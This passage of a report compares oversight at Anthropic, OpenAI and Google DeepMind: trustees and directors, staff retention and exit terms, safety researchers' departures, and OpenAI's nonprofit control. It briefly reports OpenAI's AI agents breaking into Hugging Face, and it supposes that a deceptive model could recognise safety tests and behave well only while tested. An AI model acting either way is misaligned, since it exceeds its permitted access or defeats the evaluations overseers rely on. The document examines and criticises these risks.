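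**Anthropic's board** consists of the Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and three directors chosen by the trust. The trust chose Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, who was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors and a deputy chief of staff in the first Trump White House. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that the trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. Until the trust fills it, the directors it chose hold half the occupied seats, not a majority.

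Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs Anthropic's trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He fits none of the five fields. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Bernanke joined in July 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, followed in October. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that one seat was still open because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

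**Alphabet.** Page, Brin, Pichai and Robin Washington, an executive at Salesforce, come from business. John Doerr and Ram Shriram are venture capitalists who backed Google early. Martin Chávez was a senior executive at Goldman Sachs, and Roger Ferguson ran the pension company TIAA after serving as vice chair of the Federal Reserve. The two scientists are Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry.

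### Who knows about AI risk?

"AI risk" covers several subjects, and some of the generalists know one of them very well. Nakasone is an expert on computer attacks, which matter because models can carry them out and because spies may try to steal the models. Fontaine knows about conflict between states, and Bernanke about financial crises. Expertise is scarce on whether the models do what their developers intend and how anyone could tell.

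Paul Christiano, who has joined the OpenAI Foundation, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing models for the US government. When he joined the Foundation, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the near term. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation said that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

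Christiano also joined Kolter on the Safety and Security Committee and, like him, attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI had promised to add a second observer and appears to have done so with Christiano, so no existing director lost a vote.

Anthropic has no AI safety specialist among its trustees, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise they are supposed to have. Christiano, who was such a specialist, was one of the first five trustees. He left in April 2024 for the government's AI Safety Institute, a few months after Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, stepped down to avoid conflicts of interest, according to the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Two more of the original trustees left in January 2026, leaving only Shah. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like "a good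 governance body, not an AI safety body".

There is a serious case for choosing trustees and directors this way. When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence from its trials, and few people in AI have worked under a rule like that. When the trust appointed Bernanke, Daniela Amodei praised his experience of studying how economies react to disruptive moments (Anthropic, 2026), a subject on which an alignment researcher would have little to offer. Experienced directors have also had practice at questioning a confident chief executive.

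Generalists may also be more independent. The field of AI safety is small, and many of its senior people have worked for the companies they would oversee. Christiano has worked at OpenAI and served on Anthropic's trust, and in his government job he has to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. But outsiders have ties to the companies too. As an AI adviser at Harvard, Stubbs helped its largest faculty get access to Claude and other models, and he left that role only weeks before becoming a trustee, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee with no shares can still take a paid job at Anthropic.

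A board made up only of generalists may not know what to ask. Suppose executives report that a new model passed every test for deception. A specialist would ask whether the model could recognise the tests, since a deceptive model would then behave well during them. A director from banking might reasonably take the result as good news. The board could hire an adviser, but only if someone realised it needed one. In accounting, American securities rules require listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert and, if not, to explain why, but there is no equivalent rule for AI risk.

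One or two specialists on each body would probably be enough, since they could raise the technical questions and the other members could weigh the answers. Alphabet's board has none and would have to rely on Google DeepMind's own staff. Anthropic could reply that its trustees mainly choose directors, so they need to be good judges of people more than technical experts. But the trustees haven't chosen an AI safety specialist as a director either. Dario Amodei, the board member who knows most about the subject, is the executive the board supervises. The trust could add specialists without removing anybody. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November, the trust had an empty seat of its own and Kreps's old board seat to fill, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

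## Where do staff come from, where do they go, and why have safety researchers left?

The boards rely on employees for most of what they know about AI risk. Many of those employees have left, sometimes for one of the other two companies. Their moves and parting statements are useful evidence about how the companies treat safety, but they are easy to misread.

### How many people work there?

Anthropic's headcount is the most reliable of the three, because the company gave it in its share sale documents, where a false figure could lead to lawsuits. It had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI is unlisted and doesn't have to publish a figure. Alphabet includes Google DeepMind's staff in a group-wide total, which was 183,323 at the end of 2024.

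| Company | Employees | Date | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 | September 2026 | The company's registration filing |
| OpenAI | About 4,500, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | People who spoke to the Financial Times |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly 6,000 | 2025 | Press estimates |

OpenAI may now be the largest of the three, if it has kept to its plan. The headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic include salespeople and lawyers, whereas many of the people who sell and host Google DeepMind's models work elsewhere in Google.

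The number of people working on safety is much harder to find, partly because there is no agreed definition of safety work. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. He had left in April, so this was an informed estimate, not a company figure. A count that also included the people who block harmful requests, test models for dangerous abilities and protect models from theft would be many times larger, so any of the companies could choose a definition that makes it look better.

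### Who stays, and who moves where?

The best-known comparison of staff retention at the three companies comes from a May 2025 report on technology hiring by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. SignalFire used career histories that its software compiles from public sources, such as online profiles, for more than 600 million people. It found that 80% of employees at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI were still there two years after joining.

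SignalFire did not publish the records behind its percentages, and it benefits from looking well informed about talent because it invests in start-ups and helps them recruit. Online profiles are also often out of date or vague. A bigger problem is that few people at Anthropic had been there long enough to be counted. The company had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 by late that year, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. In a group of 100 people, the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind would be two people, which makes it easier to dismiss than the 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

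SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. If these ratios compare the number of moves, company size explains much of the difference, because a company with six times as many engineers would lose six times as many to the other even if everyone were equally likely to switch. In early 2025, Google DeepMind was roughly six times as large as Anthropic, and OpenAI was two or three times as large. Adjusting for size would leave Anthropic ahead by about two to one against Google DeepMind and three to one against OpenAI. Anthropic was also growing fast, so it had more jobs to offer.

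Newer evidence is thinner. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated in November 2026 that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Growth alone would produce that number, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has trouble keeping staff. The company's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, according to DoNews' *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (2026), which means it doubled about every nine months. At that rate, half the staff would have joined in the previous nine months even if nobody had left. The estimate does suggest that most employees joined after Anthropic was a small research group, so they know its early culture only secondhand.

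Safety researchers also move between the companies and the organisations that check them. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic and then at the British government's AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI. Some moves go against the general trend. In early 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead its preparations for severe risks.

### Pay, shares and exit terms

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). DoNews put the part paid in shares at $1.1 billion, which works out to about $69,000 per employee per month. These monthly figures are averages of accounting costs, so a few very large awards could pull them well above what a typical employee gets.

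Technology companies usually hand over shares in instalments, and anyone who leaves gives up the instalments still to come. An employee who is worried about safety therefore regularly has a large financial reason to wait another few months. Kedrosky argued that newer employees have stock at much higher prices than early ones. Early employees can probably afford to resign on principle, while newer colleagues would give up most of what they came for. Some people leave anyway. Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta in September, a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

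Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take back vested equity, the shares that employees had already earned. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees risked losing it unless they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff turned their shares into cash. Because the company was unlisted, exclusion could be nearly as bad as losing the shares.

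Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat of losing it can keep people quiet. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which confirms that employees may report to regulators, though they must still keep trade secrets.

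The other two companies also placed restrictions on departing staff. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind has used contracts in Britain that stop some departing staff from working for a competitor for up to a year, which is a long time in this field, though it pays them during that period. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce such clauses, so they may explain some of Google DeepMind's high retention in SignalFire's figures.

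Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees who work on the most severe risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on it. It probably doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist or an outside research group.

### The departures

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both announced in mid-May 2024 that they were resigning. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved the remaining members to other groups. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman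 answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune later reported that the team had never received its promised share of computing power, which supports Leike's complaint about computing power.

Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research. John Schulman followed in August. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but that OpenAI's leaders had supported work on it. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024 to publish more freely. He thought no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready. Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

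OpenAI's next cluster of safety departures came in 2026. In July, its head of safety systems announced that he was leaving, days before OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain lists his exit among the warning signs about OpenAI's oversight but gives no reason for it. The break-in happened too late to be the reason, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble with the same agents.

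David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he argued that OpenAI releases its models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant, where operators can't wait for a meltdown to learn from. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That doesn't answer his objection to relying on improvements after each failure.

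In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In their open letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI denied.

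The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. No one can judge either case without the material and the exact rules. But even if OpenAI was right, colleagues can become more cautious because they can't tell exactly what is allowed either. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the letter's warning that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what its staff may tell an evaluator, without discussing the three cases.

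Anthropic's most famous resignation is Jacob Coxon's, on September 8, 2026. He worked on pretraining rather than safety. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument. Coxon accepted that the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was real but thought it inadequate given the competitive pressure. He said researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He was leaving the industry altogether.

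Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply, which was personal and not the company's, confirms Coxon's main factual claim. It also suggests that Anthropic's staff can speak quite freely, since senior employees rarely agree in public with someone who has just called their employer irresponsible.

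Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who led a team at Anthropic working on safeguards against misuse, left in February 2026. In a public letter, he said the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he made few specific complaints about Anthropic.

Google has had fewer public departures of this kind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left in May 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He said the company had acted very responsibly. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025, partly because he disagreed with DeepMind's leaders about publishing security research. Other employees have resigned over military work, which is a separate dispute.

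### Why a count of resignations measures little

On these cases alone, OpenAI looks worst and Google DeepMind best, but the ranking is weak because the three companies employ more than 15,000 people and only about a dozen cases are public. A useful comparison would need the share of safety staff who leave each year and the same figure for other staff. The share for safety staff can't be calculated because the total number of safety staff is missing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that OpenAI also lost many senior people in 2026 who did not work on safety, including the executives Brad Lightcap and Denise Dresser. Some of its safety staff would therefore probably have left in any case.

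Public resignations also depend on who joined. People who take a job because a company promises to be careful are more likely to resign publicly when it disappoints them. A developer that hired nobody who cared about safety would have no safety resignations. This should make Anthropic and OpenAI look worse than a company that is less ambitious about safety, and it may make Google DeepMind look better, since a safety researcher there is one of almost 200,000 Alphabet employees.

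Exit terms distort the count over time, because few people criticised OpenAI while their shares were at risk. The rise in criticism after May 2024 partly reflects the end of that threat. Attention also depends more on how dramatic a statement is than on how much the person making it knows. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 104 million views within a day. The departure of OpenAI's head of safety systems, who must have known far more about the company's safeguards, drew much less attention.

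What employees say when they resign is more useful than the fact that they resigned. Leike's claim about computing power and Robinson's account of how OpenAI handles launches, for example, are specific enough for other employees or a regulator to check.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, the day the three fired researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning and now runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safer AI. In CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, from the same year, he says that the companies race fiercely "even when they're led by people with goodwill", because one that held back would disappear. If he is right, good employees can't fix a company from inside any more than good leaders can. He proposes democratic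 rules that bind every company.

Anthropic's argument for building frontier models is also an argument for staying at an AI company. The companies have the best models and make the decisions about them. If careful people leave, less careful people may take their jobs. Outside projects may also be too slow. Critics of Yoshua Bengio's design for an AI that makes honest predictions think it could arrive too late to matter because the frontier moves so fast and is so expensive to match, according to Rob Wiblin's interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*.

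The effect of quitting depends on the job. When Coxon stopped training models, he stopped contributing to what he feared. If a researcher who monitors models for deception quits, training continues with less protection. Bengio's advice is therefore most convincing for people who make models more capable. Safety researchers can use this argument to defend staying only up to a point, because their work also makes models easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, began as alignment research and helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Employing safety researchers also reassures customers, regulators and new recruits, whether or not executives listen to the researchers.

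An employee who stays at a company to influence it should be able to name a decision that changed because they stayed. They should also be suspicious of this argument for staying if $69,000 a month depends on accepting it. The argument assumes that the company will tolerate employees who push for change. Korbak and Balesni stayed at OpenAI, worked with outsiders on monitoring and investigating its models, and lost their jobs. If their account is accurate, it is a strong reason to doubt that staying gives employees influence at OpenAI.

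## Who controls OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, legally controls OpenAI because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group. It is less clear whether the Foundation's directors would use this power against the company's management, or would succeed if they did. An earlier nonprofit board tried to use its power against management in 2023 and lost within a week.

### The nonprofit and the capped-profit company

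OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return no more than $1 billion. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A company that built AGI might earn more than any business in history, and most of that money would go to a charity.

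The nonprofit managed the subsidiary directly, and investors had no vote on its board. The nonprofit also kept the right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out, and the nonprofit's directors were to decide when OpenAI had built it. In principle, they could have declared a new model to be AGI and refused to sell it to anyone.

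### November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; D'Angelo; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company the same day. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples.

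The directors had the legal right to do this. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard the news only shortly before the public did. But OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft's computers, and the board couldn't stop either from siding with Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned.

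Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had given them little reason to change their minds. Employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead after a mass resignation.

By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had announced Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined. The old directors won two concessions. Altman and Brockman initially stayed off the new board, and the company agreed to an independent investigation. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority after losing trust in Altman, but that his conduct didn't require them to dismiss him. It also found that they hadn't acted out of concern about the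 safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

Toner gave a different account two months later. She said that Altman had repeatedly misled the board, including about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Nonprofit control may still be worth something, because the directors made mistakes that another board could avoid. They hadn't found a successor the staff would accept, and they never explained their decision to the people they needed to persuade. A board that could cite a documented safety failure might have kept more of the staff's support. But it would still face employees whose wealth depends on the company's value, and they have far more to lose now that investors value OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars.

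### How the 2025 reorganisation divided money and votes

Altman's removal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would own some of the PBC's shares and fund work in health care, education and science. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) assured Bonta's office that the nonprofit would control the new company and own a large part of it.

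The reorganisation took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group, October 2025 | Value at the time | Power over the Group's directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | About $130 billion | Appoints all of them and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion | Can vote with other stockholders to remove some |
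| Current and former staff, other investors | 47% | About $235 billion | Can vote with other stockholders to remove some |

OpenAI has not updated these percentages in its account of its structure, but the current ones can be roughly estimated. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. That is about 23% of the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, or less if the $200 billion includes the Foundation's right to receive more shares. If Microsoft's share has shrunk in the same proportion, it is now about 24%, which leaves about 53% for staff and other investors. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that Deutscher reported in November, the Foundation's 23% would be worth roughly $290 billion.

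The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps in exchange for its ordinary shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. Suppose the old caps added up to $200 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $150 billion, the Foundation would have received almost nothing under the caps but would get $39 billion from a 26% share. If OpenAI paid out $2 trillion, the Foundation would have received $1.8 trillion under the caps but would get only $520 billion from a 26% share. The exchange therefore leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse off if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the real caps or the full terms of the warrant, so outsiders can't judge whether the exchange was fair. The Foundation's rights to further shares were worth about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, on top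 of $140.2 billion in equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a separate class of stock, called Class N, that only it holds, so selling ordinary shares to new investors doesn't weaken that power. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI Group's stockholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation can't dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

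Based on the October 2025 stakes, and assuming one vote per share, investors and staff could remove a director against the Foundation's wishes only if holders of about 90% of the shares it doesn't own agreed. They couldn't do it without Microsoft. Stockholders could therefore remove a director for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. Still, investors had no such power in November 2023, and a director who expects to be removed may be more reluctant to delay a profitable model.

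Microsoft also gained a stronger contract. It will have access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them, according to Fortune (2025). The Foundation's directors can no longer cut off Microsoft's access by declaring that OpenAI has built AGI. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

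Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI made 20 commitments, which this report calls the restructuring agreements. OpenAI can't end its memorandum with the California Attorney General without the state's consent, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over it.

The most basic commitment is that the Foundation keeps control. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell most of its assets, to change its governance guidelines or, with some exceptions, to create new shares with votes in director elections. The weak point is that the Foundation's own board may give up its Class N stock. It would have to give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. The Attorney General would then have time to go to court, but could not veto the decision.

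OpenAI Group differs most from an ordinary PBC in that its directors may consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. When they discuss whether a model is safe enough to release, they may not consider the revenue that a delay would lose. On other matters, they balance the mission against other interests, as directors of any PBC do. Before the reorganisation, the mission came first in every decision.

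This makes the boundary of "safety and security" very important, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly where it is. Releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety decision. Cutting the number of people who monitor AI agents might be a safety decision or a budget decision. Lobbying against a safety law seems to fall outside the rule, and Not For Private Gain regretted that in its 2025 statement.

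The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the strongest specific powers. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised to sign a contract that would give the committee the right to approve the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI hasn't published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that details the committee's authority. Kolter, the committee's chair, is entitled to everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety.

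The attorneys general can also ask questions. Senior executives of the Group must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet them twice a year. California can hire experts to examine certain major transactions at the Foundation's expense.

### Two requests for delay

When the reorganisation was announced, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He said there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

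On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally requested that OpenAI delay a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quoted the testimony from the trial transcript and rated OpenAI as complying with this part of the agreements.

Kolter was under oath and in a position to know, so it is reasonable to believe that the delays happened. Their importance is much less clear, because he didn't say publicly which models they affected, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. His description would fit a two-day delay to finish a test or a two-month delay over a dangerous ability. Kolter had chaired the committee since September 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the restructuring agreements. The lack of pushback could mean that executives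 respect the committee, or that it has never asked them to give up much.

Kolter was testifying in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had given the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose for their own benefit. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026 but did not change who controls the company. In September, Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and its powers over directors. Altman is still chief executive. The lawsuit was more useful to outsiders as a source of testimony and documents that OpenAI would probably never have published voluntarily.

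The committee's role in the events before the 2026 agent break-ins would be a better test of its oversight than two delays that have not been described. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, but it has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A committee can review every launch carefully and still miss a danger that appears during internal testing, especially if it learns about problems only when executives ask it to approve a model.

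### Part-time directors without a staff

The SSC's members are part-time directors with other jobs, and they oversee a company that releases models every few weeks. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September.

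Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that OpenAI Group is the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research staff, and it makes sense for the people who build the models to do most of that research. His answer is still worrying, because the agreements make the Foundation responsible for checking the Group's safety decisions, and it can't do that well if it relies entirely on the people who made them.

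The Foundation could fix this without anyone's permission. OpenAI Group must give it, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for the mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Staff on loan from the Group might hesitate to criticise their employer, so it would be better for the Foundation to hire its own, which it can afford to do. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) ranks the Foundation first among American charities on paper, and EconoTimes reported that it gave away only about $41 million in 2025.

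OpenAI may already provide support that it hasn't announced. If so, it could easily answer this criticism by publishing how many people work for the committee and what they can see.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the Group, which the Foundation oversees, so they are responsible for overseeing themselves. On most business questions, they must balance the mission against stockholders' interests as Group directors, but put the mission first as Foundation directors. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". It does keep the Foundation's board informed about the business, and two hostile boards could paralyse the company.

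But the overlap also extends to the SSC. When Kolter became its chair, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who all now sit on both boards. If they are still members, they outnumber Kolter and Christiano three to two. The mission-only rule applies to them when they act for the committee, but no outsider can check what they considered when they voted.

The agreements deal with this mainly through annual training for each board on directors' duties. The Group's chief compliance officer gives it with outside lawyers, which is an odd choice because the training covers when directors should resist the Group.

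Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Vélez and Vince run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Taylor's start-up, Sierra, is an OpenAI partner. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from the first anniversary of the agreements, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares. It puts Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. A House of Representatives committee is investigating.

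The agreements require a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies. A director with money in a supplier has a reason to want OpenAI to keep growing quickly, even if that director owns no shares in OpenAI. These ties don't prove that any director made a bad decision, and buying chips from Cerebras may have been good for OpenAI.

The Foundation has a similar incentive. Its warrant pays out if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would bias the SSC towards speed. The incentive is probably weaker than that. OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires, around 2040, so releasing a model three months early would add little to the payout, and a disaster could make the warrant worthless. The Foundation's ordinary shares put more pressure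 on it, because they fund its grants and lose value whenever investors are disappointed.

### Does Christiano count as the second separate director?

Kolter was the only director who served on the Foundation's board alone, and OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second. Early in September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI still hadn't named one. On September 9, the Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board. The announcement puts him only on that board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, which would have left the requirement unmet.

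Kolter and Christiano clearly satisfy the requirement in Delaware's summary that the Foundation have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who don't serve on the Group's board. It is less clear that they satisfy California's memorandum, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board (NFP is the memorandum's abbreviation for the nonprofit).

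"Current" could mean someone who was a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum in October 2025. On that reading, one of the seven people then on both boards had to leave the Group's board, and Christiano doesn't count because he joined later. OpenAI's statement that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board supports this reading. But "current" could also mean anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives, which would include Christiano.

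Satisfying the second reading is probably enough to comply. Both states wanted a second separate director, and it would be strange to reject one who knows more about AI risk than anyone he might have replaced. *OpenAI Report Card* also accepts that the appointment met the requirement, though "just barely". Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum, so a critic who prefers the stricter reading would have to persuade the Attorney General to argue for it.

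The stricter reading would have separated the boards more. In October 2025, one of the Foundation's eight directors (13%) did not sit on the Group's board. Now two of eleven (18%) do not. If an existing director had also left the Group's board, the figure would be three of eleven (27%). Because OpenAI added Vélez and Vince to both boards, the number of people with divided duties has risen from seven to nine. Christiano improves the committee's expertise much more than he changes the balance of votes.

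### The annual mission report

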